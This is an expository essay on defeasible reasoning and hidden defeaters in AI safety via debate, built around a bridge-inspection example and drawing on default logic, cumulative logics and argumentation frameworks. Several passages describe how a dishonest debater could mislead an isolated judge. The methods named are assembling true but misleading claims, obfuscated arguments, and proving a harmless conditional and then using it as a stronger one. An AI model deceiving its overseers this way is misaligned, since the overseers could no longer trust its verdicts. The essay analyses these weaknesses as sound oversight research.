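# Defeasible inference and hidden defeaters when reasoning steps are judged in isolation

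## Defeasible steps and how debate puts them before a judge

A defeasible inference is one that is reasonable given its premises but that a reasoner may have to withdraw on learning more. Suppose a road bridge passed its inspection in May. Bridges that pass inspection are normally safe to load, so an engineer who knows nothing else about the bridge can reasonably conclude that it is safe to load today and let trucks across. But the premises do not guarantee this conclusion. If a sensor on the bridge shows a crack this morning, the engineer should close the road, even though both premises are still true.

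AI safety via debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems whose work is too complicated for people to check directly. Two AI systems argue over an answer, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, decides between them. Much of its appeal is that the judge doesn't need to master the whole subject. The debaters can narrow their disagreement to one step, meaning a move from stated premises to a single conclusion, and the judge can rule on that step alone. If the step resembles the bridge argument, a careful judge may approve it without seeing the fact that defeats it, such as the crack.

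### Deductive and defeasible steps

In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock distinguishes deductive from defeasible arguments. Anyone who denies the conclusion of a deductive argument must also deny one of its premises, but new information can force a reasoner to give up the conclusion of a defeasible argument without giving up any premise. For example, someone who has seen only white swans may conclude that all swans are white. Seeing a black swan in Australia would refute that conclusion, but it would still be true that all the earlier swans were white.

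The bridge argument combines two patterns that Pollock describes. One is the statistical syllogism, which infers "this is a B" from "this is an A, and an A is very probably a B". The other is temporal projection, the presumption that what was true a while ago is still true, which the argument uses to extend its conclusion about May to today. Either can fail without the other. The bridge may have been one of the rare bad ones that pass, or it may have been good in May and cracked since.

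Logicians describe the same contrast in terms of monotonicity. A logic is monotonic if adding premises never removes a conclusion. That is, if a set of premises Γ entails C, then Γ together with any further premises Δ also entails C. Deductive consequence has this property, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains, but defeasible consequence does not. Non-monotonic formal systems often use default rules, which allow a conclusion as long as nothing known conflicts with it.

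Pollock calls information that forces a retraction a defeater and distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater, such as the crack, is a reason to think the conclusion false. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between premises and conclusion without supporting the opposite conclusion. Suppose the inspector's gauge was faulty. The bridge still passed, and it may be in perfect repair, but the engineer can now infer very little about its condition from the pass.

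Defeaters can themselves be defeated. If a second gauge gave the same reading in May, the fault in the first no longer matters and the original argument is back in force, which Pollock calls reinstatement. But the second gauge's reading doesn't address the crack. If an engineer learns these facts one at a time, good reasoning should lead them to think the bridge safe on hearing of the pass, suspend judgement on hearing of the faulty gauge, think it safe again on hearing of the second gauge, and close it on hearing of the crack.

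A step is locally valid if a competent judge would accept it on its stated premises alone. Both a short, correct deduction and the bridge step are locally valid. Because deduction is monotonic, adding facts from the wider argument cannot invalidate the deduction, but the judge's approval of the bridge step holds only for the premises the judge considered.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) raises the worry that debaters cannot stick to deductions, because some truths may be knowable only through heuristics learned from many examples. It suggests that AI research plans may be hard to defend deductively for this reason. A debate about such matters will contain defeasible steps.

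### How a debate reaches the judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe the original debate game in *AI safety via debate*. Two agents receive a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question for any particular setting.

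Counting primes shows how debate can shrink a large dispute. Alice states how many primes there are in a huge range and how many are in its lower half, which also fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After enough rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. With some addition and subtraction and that one test, the judge settles a question that would take far too long to settle directly.

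In the 2018 proposal, the judge sees the question, both answers and every statement in the debate. The debate follows only one path through the much larger tree of arguments the agents could have had. Later versions introduce an isolated judge, who sees a step's premises and conclusion but not the rest of the argument or its sources. These versions differ in how much they isolate the judge.

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes experiments with a recursive debate format at OpenAI in late 2019. Each debater supports a position with a few short claims, the other objects, and one contested objection becomes the topic of the next round. Whoever wins the last and narrowest round wins the whole debate. The judge still receives the earlier rounds, but mainly to help them understand the final one. In the protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026),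 Alice splits a claim into subclaims, and Bob either objects that her split is too sensitive to small errors or picks a subclaim to pursue. After a fixed number of rounds, a human evaluates only the subclaim that is left. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a simpler protocol in which one AI writes out every step of its work, the other points to a step it says is wrong, and the verifier reads and rules on that step.

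The research organisation Ought (2020) took isolated judging furthest in practice. Its experts built trees of claims about film reviews, and each participant judged one step of a tree without seeing the others. Ought calls this factored evaluation, and says the stepwise judging is its main difference from debate as Irving and colleagues described it. Judges are isolated because human judgement is slow and expensive, and the computational analysis of debate largely concerns how little human judgement a protocol needs.

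In a recursive debate about the bridge, Alice claims that it is safe to load and offers two subclaims, that it passed in May and that bridges that pass are normally safe. Bob knows about the crack, but if the rules make him dispute one of her subclaims, he cannot show what is wrong with her argument, because both are true. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report this problem with human debaters. A dishonest debater could assemble claims that were each correct but misleading together. The honest debater, who defends the correct answer and makes only claims they believe, had to go into one of the claims and so never reached the fault. To address this, Barnes and Christiano added a question to every round about which answer is better given everything said in that round. Bob can then dispute the inference itself, but he still has to tell the judge about the crack, since a judge who sees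 only Alice's two premises and her conclusion ought to side with her.

### Completeness and soundness

Two properties state what a debate protocol should achieve. As Li and colleagues define them, completeness requires that when a claim is correct, the debater defending it can always win by arguing honestly and correctly, whatever the opponent does. Soundness requires that when a claim is incorrect, an opponent who honestly follows the protocol wins with overwhelming probability, whatever the defender does. Put another way, no strategy gets a wrong answer accepted, beyond a small probability, against an honest and capable opponent. (Logicians also call an argument sound when it is valid and its premises are true. That is a different use of the word.)

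A hidden defeater, one that exists but that the judge doesn't see, can damage either property. If the bridge is cracked and the judge hears only about May, a wrong answer wins. The definition of soundness assumes an opponent who plays well, so the guarantee doesn't cover a case where Bob knew about the crack and could have raised it but kept quiet. Soundness fails only if Bob did everything the protocol asks of an honest player and the judge still never learned of the crack. Much of the disagreement about hidden defeaters is over how often that happens.

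Completeness suffers when the judge never hears a fact that would have rescued a true conclusion. Suppose the bridge is fine. If Bob truthfully reports that the gauge was faulty and the judge never hears about the second gauge, Alice loses even though her answer is right. Philosophers know this pattern from a case in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*. A witness sees Tom Grabit steal a library book. Tom's mother has said that he was abroad and that his identical twin was in the library, but she is a compulsive liar and there is no twin. Someone who learned only that she had said this would doubt the sighting and be further from the truth than before. Giving a judge more true facts therefore does not always help.

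### Where a defeater can hide

The same encyclopedia separates mental state defeaters, which are experiences or beliefs of the person reasoning, from propositional defeaters, which are true facts outside that person's view. A hidden defeater is close to the propositional sort. In the standard example, Henry drives through a town full of papier-mâché barn fronts, looks at the one real barn nearby, and believes he sees a barn. His belief is reasonable, but learning about the barn fronts would undo his justification. An isolated judge who approves the bridge step is in a similar position, except that Henry's belief is true and the judge's may be false if the bridge is cracked. The location of the missing fact matters for debate because it determines who could supply it.

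The defeater may be in another step of the same argument. Alice might mention the sensor's alarm while arguing elsewhere that the monitoring equipment works. Barnes and colleagues give a subtler case from a physics debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside. One debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, and so the water spills over. The debater could take "the iceberg" to mean only the ice when challenged on the displacement, and to include the air when challenged on the spilling. Each step looks passable under its own meaning, but the meaning used in the other step defeats the inference, and a judge has to see both steps to notice. Barnes and colleagues expected this kind of problem whenever a protocol isolates a small piece of an argument and drops the context. A judge with the full transcript at least has the information needed to catch it.

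A defeater can also be in a part of a source document that the judge hasn't seen. The inspection report might record on a later page that the gauge was overdue for calibration. Much of the early experimental work on debate deliberately shows the judge less than the debaters see. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes reading-comprehension experiments in which the debaters have a text and the judge sees only short verified quotes from it. Ought expressed the problem in probabilities. For some false claims S, a short quote q made S likely, with P(S | q) above 0.6, but the full text t made it unlikely, with P(S | q, t) below 0.1. One such claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The quotes called the characters "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer meant as a comment on their maturity, and other parts of the review showed that they were older. An opponent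 can know the defeater and still struggle to convey it, because the relevant context may be spread too widely across the review to fit in a short quote.

Sometimes the defeater is general knowledge that the judge lacks or fails to recall. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice says the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge had forgotten about the passport and had not heard of the expedited service. These two facts correspond to the faulty gauge and the second gauge. Debate works best in this kind of case because one sentence from the right debater fills either gap, provided that the rules allow the sentence and the judge believes it.

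Finally, even skilled debaters cannot bring out facts that neither of them knows, such as a flaw inside a weld that no instrument has reached. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that when scientific laws admit exceptions, many of the exceptions are cases nobody has met yet, or could perhaps even imagine. The best honest answer about the bridge may then be that nobody can tell, and Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can show that it is justified. They concede that this needs a balance, because debate would be useless if a debater could always win by pleading ignorance.

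Reading the whole transcript exposes defeaters in the first of these places, but by itself does little to reveal those in the others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart saw a similar problem in courts, where a judge in a contract case has to decide on an incomplete set of facts because the two parties choose which facts to present.

### False premises and faulty deductions

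Two other faults can lead a judge to a wrong conclusion and are easily mistaken for hidden defeaters. If the bridge never passed in May, Alice's argument has a false premise. The judge can see that premise, and Bob can dispute it in the next round, as recursive debate normally allows. If Alice argues that every bridge that passed is safe, that this bridge is safe, and that it therefore passed, she has made an error in deduction, which a more careful judge would spot from the argument alone. With a hidden defeater, the stated premises are true, and more care does not help because the fact that defeats the inference is missing from what the judge sees.

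The obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano describe are a different problem. A dishonest debater builds an argument so long that neither side can find the flawed step, even though both know the conclusion is wrong. The difficulty is finding a flaw that the argument already contains, whereas the crack in the bridge was never part of Alice's argument.

Whether a flaw counts as a hidden defeater or a false premise depends partly on how the argument is written. Alice could add a premise saying that nothing has happened to the bridge since May and nothing was wrong with the inspection. With minor changes, her argument then becomes deductive, and the crack shows that one of her premises is false. This helps because it gives Bob a stated premise to attack. But the judge is no better able than before to tell whether the new premise is true, and Alice cannot prove it by ruling out possible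 exceptions one at a time, because nobody has a complete list of them.

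## Why valid-looking steps need not add up in non-monotonic logic

If careful judges approve every step of a deductive argument, its conclusion follows from its premises. This is why mathematicians can check a long proof line by line, and why splitting a debate into small steps looks safe. But one line in the short proof that step-checking works fails for defeasible steps.

### Where the deductive proof breaks

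Let Γ be the premises of a whole argument, and let c₁, c₂, …, cₙ be the conclusions of its steps in order. Step i draws cᵢ from a small set of premises Pᵢ, all of which come from Γ or from earlier conclusions. Suppose that a separate isolated judge looks at each step and correctly finds that Pᵢ entails cᵢ. Then Γ entails cₙ:

1. Take any step i, and assume that Γ entails all the conclusions before it. (Before the first step there are none.)
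2. The judge of step i has established that Pᵢ entails cᵢ.
3. Γ together with the earlier conclusions contains everything in Pᵢ. By monotonicity, this larger set also entails cᵢ.
4. Γ already entails the earlier conclusions, so dropping them loses nothing, and Γ alone entails cᵢ.
5. The same reasoning applies to the next step, and so on up to cₙ.

Only line 3 fails. The judge approved cᵢ based on Pᵢ, but line 3 extends that approval to a larger set that the judge never saw. In the bridge argument, the larger set might include a sensor alarm that Alice mentioned in another step. Even a fact that nobody mentioned can defeat a defeasible step, whereas monotonicity keeps a deduction valid whatever facts are added.

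Computer scientists ran into the same problem when they built expert systems out of separate if-then rules. Heckerman and Horvitz, in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, show that beliefs held with certainty are more modular than uncertain ones. *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* distinguishes syntactic from semantic modularity. Rules for plausible reasoning are syntactically modular, which means roughly that an engineer can add or delete one without rewriting the others. But they are rarely semantically modular, because what a rule supports depends on what else is in the system. The paper's example is the method for handling uncertainty in MYCIN, an early medical expert system. Treating MYCIN-style rules as semantically modular imposes strong restrictions that practical applications seldom meet.

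### Reiter's default rule

Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, proposed a logic for reasoners who must make assumptions about a world they know only in part. Its basic tool is the default rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) writes as (γ : θ) / τ, where γ is the prerequisite, θ the justification and τ the conclusion. A reasoner who knows γ, and has no evidence that θ might be false, may infer τ.

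For the bridge, the prerequisite is that it passed in May, and both the justification and the conclusion are that it is safe today. The name "justification" is slightly misleading, because θ only has to be consistent with everything else the reasoner accepts, even if the reasoner has no grounds for it.

The formal definition makes "everything else" precise. An extension E is a set of conclusions that a reasoner can consistently draw from the facts Γ and the available defaults. It is the union of stages E₀, E₁, E₂ and so on. E₀ is Γ, and each later stage Eₙ₊₁ contains the deductive consequences of Eₙ plus the conclusion τ of every default that meets two conditions:

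- the prerequisite γ is in Eₙ
- the negation of the justification, ¬θ, is not in E

A default's prerequisite only has to have been derived by the current stage, but its justification has to be consistent with the finished extension E. This makes the definition of E circular, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that one essentially has to guess an extension and then verify the guess. A judge who sees only one step can check whether it states its prerequisite, but can't test its justification because the step doesn't contain E.

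Suppose the judge's knowledge base contains only the fact that the bridge passed. The natural guess for E consists of this fact, the conclusion that the bridge is safe, and everything that follows from the two. Nothing in this set contradicts the justification, so the default applies, the guess is correct, and the judge approves the step.

A full knowledge base might contain three more entries: the sensor's alarm went off this morning, this alarm means a crack, and cracked bridges are unsafe. It then follows by deduction alone that the bridge is unsafe. Any candidate for E must contain that conclusion, so the default cannot apply, even though its prerequisite is still true and the step is word for word the one the judge approved.

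The three entries in the full base contradict the justification only when all of them are combined, so a judge who searched the file for "the bridge is unsafe" would find nothing. In first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", no algorithm can carry out such consistency checks in general. A small file like this one is easy to check, but a judge who is given more context also has more entries to combine.

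A faulty gauge undercuts the inference but is consistent with the bridge being safe, so the default as written would still apply. To prevent this, whoever writes the rule has to think of gauges in advance and include a longer justification, such as "the bridge is safe and the gauge was accurate". News of the fault then stops the rule from applying and leaves the question open, as it should.

Defaults can also conflict. In a well-known example, Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are typically pacifists, and Republicans typically are not. If one judge sees only the step from Quaker to pacifist and another sees only the step from Republican to non-pacifist, both should approve, and together they will have approved a contradiction. Default logic gives two extensions, one for each answer. A sceptical reasoner, who accepts only what holds in every extension, concludes nothing about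 Nixon's pacifism, while a credulous one entertains both answers. Argumentation theory studies such conflicts as graphs of arguments that attack one another.

### A chain of good steps with a false conclusion

Steps that each look valid can fail to support a conclusion even when the argument mentions every relevant fact about the case. Suppose that 38 of the 40 bridges with a certain kind of weld passed inspection. Nationwide, 1,000 bridges passed, and 950 of those are safe. Bridges with this weld therefore normally pass, and bridges that pass are normally safe, and both rates are 95 per cent. These two steps do not establish that a bridge with this weld is probably safe.

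All 40 could be unsafe, for example if the weld has a flaw that the inspectors' gauges cannot detect. The 38 that passed would then be among the 50 unsafe bridges that passed, and the two that failed would be unsafe as well. The conclusion would be wrong every time, even though all the figures are correct.

The judge of the second step sees a bridge that passed, and 950 in 1,000 is the right figure for such a bridge. The defeater is that the bridge has the weld, the fact Alice's argument started from. A judge who read both steps could at least ask how many bridges have the weld, passed, and are safe. The answer is 0 out of 38, which appears in neither step. Many non-monotonic logics follow a specificity principle: an inference from a narrower class overrides a conflicting inference from a broader one. The judge of the second step cannot apply this principle because they see only the broader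 class.

The order of the steps matters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an observation by Ford about arguments that mix defeasible and deductive steps. If 38 of the 40 bridges passed and every bridge that passed is safe, at least 38 of the 40 are safe. But if all 40 passed and 950 of the 1,000 that passed are safe, there may again be no safe bridge among the 40. A deductive step after a defeasible one therefore loses no support for the conclusion, but a single defeasible step after a deductive one can lose all of it.

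Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor show in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* that replacing the percentages with a better definition of "normally" would not make chaining valid. They study which rules a relation of the form "if α, normally β", written here as α ⇝ β, should obey. They prove that, given a few basic rules, chaining (from α ⇝ β and β ⇝ γ, infer α ⇝ γ) is equivalent to monotonicity.

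If a logic permits chaining, no added fact can remove a conclusion. For example, any bridge that passed and has a crack is a bridge that passed. This is a deduction, and Kraus and colleagues count deductions as cases of ⇝. Chaining it with "bridges that pass are normally safe" gives the conclusion that bridges that passed and have a crack are normally safe. The same argument works with any other fact in place of the crack. Defeasible reasoning therefore requires giving up the assumption that two acceptable steps with a shared middle term always make an acceptable argument.

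### What a step-checker can still conclude

Two weaker rules survive in many non-monotonic logics, and Kraus and colleagues include both in what they regard as the minimum for a logical system:

- **Cut:** from α ⇝ β and (α and β) ⇝ γ, infer α ⇝ γ.
- **Cautious monotonicity:** from α ⇝ β and α ⇝ γ, infer (α and β) ⇝ γ.

Cut is like chaining, but its second step keeps α among the premises. In the weld example, this means asking how many of the bridges that have the weld and passed are safe, which makes the problem obvious immediately.

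Cut is also the principle behind line 4 of the deductive proof, and most of that proof still works if the judge tests each step on all of Γ plus the earlier conclusions, rather than on its own small set Pᵢ. If Γ ⇝ c₁, and (Γ and c₁) ⇝ c₂, then Γ ⇝ c₂ by Cut. Another rule that Kraus and colleagues derive combines the two results into Γ ⇝ (c₁ and c₂), and the next step can start from there. The judge still assesses only one short inference at a time, but must see all the premises, so the steps are no longer judged in isolation. The final result, Γ ⇝ cₙ, is itself defeasible, and a fact outside Γ can still overturn it.

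Cautious monotonicity helps determine which facts a protocol can withhold from the judge. Together with Cut, it implies that if α ⇝ β, then α alone and α with β have the same plausible consequences. Learning something one already had good reason to expect therefore changes nothing. For example, if bridges that passed inspection normally have a certificate on file, telling a judge who knows only that a bridge passed about its certificate makes no difference. A defeater has to be a fact that the judge would not expect from their premises, such as a crack. A protocol could therefore safely omit the unsurprising facts, provided that someone who has seen all the facts can tell which ones would surprise the judge.

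A stronger rule, rational monotony, would narrow the search further. Under this rule, a new fact can remove a conclusion only if the premises gave reason to disbelieve that fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the rule more controversial and cites a counterexample by Stalnaker, so the rule is a doubtful basis for deciding what a judge may safely ignore.

Even the two weaker rules do not always hold. Kraus and colleagues point out that both fail if α ⇝ β means that the probability of β given α reaches some fixed threshold short of certainty. Suppose the threshold is 95 per cent and 40 bridges have a different weld. If 38 passed and 37 of those are safe, both of the steps that Cut requires meet the threshold. But if the two that did not pass are unsafe, only 37 of the 40 are safe, which is 92.5 per cent. Cautious monotonicity can fail too. If 38 of the 40 passed and 38 are safe,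 but only 36 both passed and are safe, then 36 of the 38 that passed are safe, or 94.7 per cent.

Bare chaining, in which judges see each step in isolation, guarantees nothing about the conclusion after two steps that each hold 95 per cent of the time. The losses are much milder when each step keeps all the earlier premises in view. A step that then holds 95 per cent of the time lowers the guaranteed probability by at most a twentieth of its current value. After fourteen such steps the guarantee is below one half, though the true probability may be higher, and a protocol designer can calculate this loss in advance.

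Reiter's logic satisfies Cut, at least for a sceptical reasoner, but can violate cautious monotonicity. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy can be translated into two odd rules about the bridge. The first is to presume that the bridge is safe. The second is that anyone who knows that "the bridge is safe or the road is closed" should conclude that the bridge is unsafe, if this is consistent with the rest of what they accept. With no other facts, only the first rule can apply at the start. It yields "safe", which implies "safe or closed", but the second rule still cannot apply because "unsafe" would contradict "safe".

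Suppose the reasoner now adds "safe or closed", which it has already inferred, as a fact. The second rule can then apply first, which produces another extension where the bridge is unsafe, so a sceptical reasoner no longer concludes that it is safe. These rules are artificial, but debaters do something similar in recursive debate when they use a settled claim as a premise later on. Whether this is harmless depends on how the judge reasons.

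### Adding "nothing is abnormal" to the premises

Alice could still make her step deductive by adding the premise that nothing has gone wrong. The computer scientist John McCarthy developed a systematic version of this repair, called circumscription, to address the qualification problem, which is that everyday rules hold only under more conditions than anyone can list. Circumscription replaces the list with a single condition, so the bridge rule becomes "every bridge that passed and is not abnormal is safe".

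The step from "passed" and "not abnormal" to "safe" is now a valid deduction that an isolated judge can check. But something has to establish that the bridge is not abnormal. Circumscription does so by assuming that as few things are abnormal as the facts allow. If P is the set of abnormal things and A(P) states what is known about it, the circumscribed theory is

A(P) ∧ ¬∃Q[A(Q) ∧ Q < P],

which means that P fits the facts and no smaller set Q would also fit them. If the only facts are the rule and the pass in May, the smallest such set is empty, so the bridge is normal and therefore safe. If the facts also include the crack, then the bridge passed and is unsafe. The rule then forces it into the set of abnormal things, and the argument for safety is gone.

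The deduction was valid both times. The change was in the premise "not abnormal", which depends on everything the reasoner knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes McCarthy's principle as a presumption that the situation contains no more oddities than "is consistent with our knowledge of it". A judge whose knowledge stops at May will find no oddities. If the debate makes "the bridge is not abnormal" a separate step, the judge of that step needs the context that judging steps in isolation was supposed to make unnecessary.

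Still, the repair records more accurately what an isolated judge has established, which is the conditional claim that the bridge is safe if nothing is abnormal. In one of the stronger systems that Kraus and colleagues study, a reasoner may infer α ⇝ (if β then γ) from (α and β) ⇝ γ. They value this rule because it shows how deductions from strong assumptions can be useful even when nobody knows whether the assumptions are true.

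The reverse move is not valid, and here the "not abnormal" notation can mislead. Of the 1,000 bridges that passed, 962 do not have the bad weld. So at least 96 per cent of them either lack the weld or are safe, and one can express this as "normally, if a bridge has the weld, it is safe". This sounds like "if a bridge has the weld, it is normally safe", which is false of all 40. Kraus and colleagues show that a plain translation into McCarthy's notation makes the two kinds of sentence logically equivalent. They add that someone using circumscription would in practice separate them by giving the two abnormalities different priorities, but that there is no standard procedure for choosing the priorities. A dishonest debater could exploit this by proving the first, harmless claim and then using it as if it were the second.

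The added premise also covers more than it appears to. *Comparing and extending the use of defeasible argumentation with quantitative data* (2022) cites a question from the computer scientist David Poole about whether a reasoner who presumes that a bird called Tweety can fly, because most birds can, may also conclude that Tweety is not a penguin or an emu. Logically, they seem committed to that conclusion, since neither can fly. In the same way, anyone who concludes from an inspection in May that the bridge is safe has also concluded that it has no crack this morning and no bad weld. The judge who accepted "nothing is abnormal" has not examined either of these conclusions.

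### When somebody can list the exceptions

A defender of step-checking can reply that judges don't need to assess "nothing is abnormal" as a whole, because Alice could name the exceptions and judges could check them one by one. Logic programming works roughly like this. In a rule such as "a bridge is safe if it passed, and there is no alarm, and there is no gauge fault", "there is no alarm" counts as true whenever the program cannot prove that there is one. The judges then have a finite list to check, as long as they can consult the sensor log and the gauge's records.

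Treating a missing entry as a "no" requires a closed world, meaning that the records are complete enough to justify that inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a travel agent who searches a database for direct flights from Oshkosh to Minsk, finds none, and tells the client that there are none. In a strict sense the agent doesn't know this, because the answer depends on the assumption that the database lists every flight.

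That assumption is sometimes justified. An airline decides which flights it runs, so it can publish a complete list. The rules of chess specify every exception to how a pawn moves. In mathematics, the problem itself can fix the list. A whole number greater than one is prime unless a smaller whole number greater than one divides it, and there are finitely many to try. Once a judge has tried them all, the argument is an ordinary deduction, and no defeater can remain.

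Engineers can list the ways a bridge can fail by studying past failures, and software that fills in missing premises might lengthen the list, but neither makes it complete, because nobody decides how bridges can fail. A highways authority could set a complete list by rule, allowing an engineer to open any bridge that passed inspection and meets none of six stated conditions. A judge could then check every condition, but this would show only that the rules permit opening the bridge. Concluding that the bridge is safe would take another defeasible step.

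An incomplete list still reduces the average error. Of the 50 unsafe bridges that passed inspection, 38 have the bad weld and 12 have other faults. If a checklist catches those 12 and rejects no safe bridges, the share of approved bridges that are unsafe falls from 5 per cent to 38 out of 988, or just under 4 per cent. A checklist that caught the weld instead would reduce it to 12 out of 962, a little over 1 per cent. These averages are reassuring if the bridges that come up for debate are a random sample, but much less so if a dishonest debater can choose the bridge, because the first checklist still lets through all 38 bridges with the bad weld.

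## How unseen counterarguments change an argument's status

A checklist treats every exception as final. If "faulty gauge" is on the list, the bridge fails the check even when a second gauge gave the same reading. To decide whether an objection succeeds, a judge has to follow the replies to it, and then the objections to those replies. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced a way to do this using only information about which arguments attack which. Much of the later research on computational argumentation builds on his method.

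### Dung's frameworks and the grounded labelling

An argumentation framework is a set of arguments together with a record of which argument attacks which. Proietti and Yuste-Ginel (2026), in *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises*, define it as a directed graph, with arguments as the nodes and attacks as the arrows. The graph leaves out everything inside the arguments. A few definitions then describe which sets of arguments a person could reasonably accept together:

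- A set is conflict-free if no member attacks a member.
- A set defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker.
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its own members.

Let A be the argument that the bridge is safe because it passed in May. Let B be the objection that the gauge was faulty, and C the reply that a second gauge gave the same reading. B attacks A, and C attacks B. Roughly, a set of arguments is admissible if it is free of contradictions and contains an answer to every recorded objection to it. The set {A} is conflict-free but not admissible, because it contains no answer to B. The set {A, C} is admissible.

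Two admissible sets can conflict. In the Nixon example, the Quaker argument and the Republican argument attack each other, and each forms an admissible set on its own because it attacks its only attacker. A cautious reasoner can avoid choosing between them by using Dung's grounded semantics, which accepts an argument only if its defence leads back to arguments that nothing attacks. Odekerken (2024), in *Arguing with incomplete information*, chose grounded semantics for police work because a wrong decision there has serious consequences, so a system should be able to abstain.

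He and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Natural Language*, write the procedure with a single function:

F(S) = {a : S defends a}

It starts from the empty set and applies F again and again. F(∅) contains exactly the arguments that nothing attacks, since they need no defence. F(F(∅)) adds the arguments that those defend, and the procedure stops when a round adds nothing. The final set, G, is the grounded extension, and it determines a label for every argument:

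- in, if the argument belongs to G
- out, if some member of G attacks it
- undecided, in all other cases

The set never shrinks between rounds, so the procedure takes at most n rounds for a framework with n arguments. In the Nixon example, both arguments are attacked, so the procedure stops at the empty set and both remain undecided.

### A growing chain

Suppose the manufacturer announces that both gauges came from one bad batch. Call this argument D. It attacks C, because two gauges with the same flaw would agree even about a bad bridge. The labels change each time the chain grows:

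| Arguments on file | In | Out |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | none |
| A, B | B | A |
| A, B, C | A, C | B |
| A, B, C, D | B, D | A, C |

When all four arguments are included, nothing attacks D, so it is accepted in the first round. D defeats C, the only argument attacking B, so B is accepted and A is rejected. In a chain like this one, A is accepted when the number of counterarguments is even and rejected when it is odd.

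If all four arguments exist, a judge who has seen only A and a judge who has seen A, B and C both accept A. The second judge has followed the dispute through an objection and a reply, but is no closer to the correct verdict than someone who read only Alice's argument. A judge who stops after B rejects A, which agrees with the full graph, but only by luck. If the gauges had come from different batches, that judge would be wrong to reject A, and the judge who had seen only A would be right to accept it. None of these judges can tell from their file whether another argument is missing.

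(Being right here means agreeing with the label in the full graph, which is not the same as being right about the bridge.)

In other graphs, a judge who sees only some of the arguments can still reach the right label. Proietti and Yuste-Ginel illustrate uncertainty with an argument that has two separate attackers, neither of which has attackers of its own. For the bridge, these could be a crack and a bad weld. Either one is enough to defeat A, so a judge who has seen one of them has the right label, and seeing the other won't change it. Partial disclosure misleads when the judge sees an objection but not the answer to it, or an answer but not the further objection to it.

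He and Liu point out that the method is monotonic within a fixed framework, where F only adds arguments, so the procedure always ends. It is non-monotonic when the framework itself changes, because adding an argument can remove a conclusion, as the table shows. Removing arguments is also risky, because a claim may become accepted once its attacker is gone. When a protocol removes B because it comes from a doubtful source, the effect is to decide in favour of A.

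A protocol can also safely show a judge only some of the arguments. As He and Liu note, the grounded label of an argument depends only on its attackers, their attackers, and so on. The protocol can leave out a dispute over who should pay for the bridge if none of its arguments leads to A through a chain of attacks. A judge who sees A, every argument that does lead to it, and all the attacks among them will find the right label even if everything else is missing. But someone who has seen the rest has to certify that the set is complete.

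### ASPIC+ and attacks on parts of an argument

In Dung's graph, someone has already decided that the faulty gauge attacks the safety argument. ASPIC+, a framework for structured argumentation, derives the attacks from what the arguments contain. *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information* (Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-part definition of an argument. Any fact in the knowledge base is an argument for itself. If there are arguments for c₁, …, cₘ, and a rule leads from these conclusions to c, then those arguments plus the rule make an argument for c. The smaller arguments inside a larger one are its sub-arguments.

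A longer version of the bridge argument has one premise and three defeasible rules:

passed in May ⇒ sound in May ⇒ sound today ⇒ safe for trucks

An attack can target a premise, a rule or a conclusion. The faulty gauge undercuts the first rule and the crack rebuts the conclusion "sound today", as in Pollock's account. A third kind of attack, undermining, disputes a premise, as a diary showing that the inspector was abroad all May would. The full version of ASPIC+ also has strict rules, which represent deductions. Opponents cannot rebut or undercut a strict rule, so to overturn a deduction they have to attack something earlier in the argument.

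An attack on any part of an argument is also an attack on every larger argument that contains that part. If the gauge was faulty, the arguments for "sound in May", "sound today" and "safe for trucks" all fail, even though the judge who approved the last rule made no mistake and the rule has not changed. In Odekerken's online shopping example, John has paid for a bicycle and waited three days, so he will probably never receive it. Together with a suspicious tracking code, this supports the conclusion that he is a victim of fraud. A police officer replies that the postal company is on strike. This reply contradicts only the intermediate conclusion that John will receive nothing, but the argument for fraud depends on that conclusion, so it fails too.

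A claim can still hold when one of its arguments is defeated. If engineers have also tested the bridge under load this week, "safe for trucks" has support that doesn't depend on the faulty gauge. Odekerken and colleagues therefore give claims their own status. A claim is defended if at least one argument for it is accepted, and out if it has arguments but accepted arguments defeat them all. It is blocked if none of its arguments is accepted but at least one is undecided, and unsatisfiable if it has no arguments.

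ASPIC+ allows an argument to chain defeasible rules, although Kraus and colleagues' results show that such chains are not valid in general. For example, "It has the weld, so it passed, so it is safe" is a legitimate ASPIC+ argument. This is workable because building an argument only makes its conclusion a candidate for acceptance. But the argument is then accepted by default until somebody adds the counterargument that bridges with this weld are unsafe. In a debate, the other debater normally has to add it.

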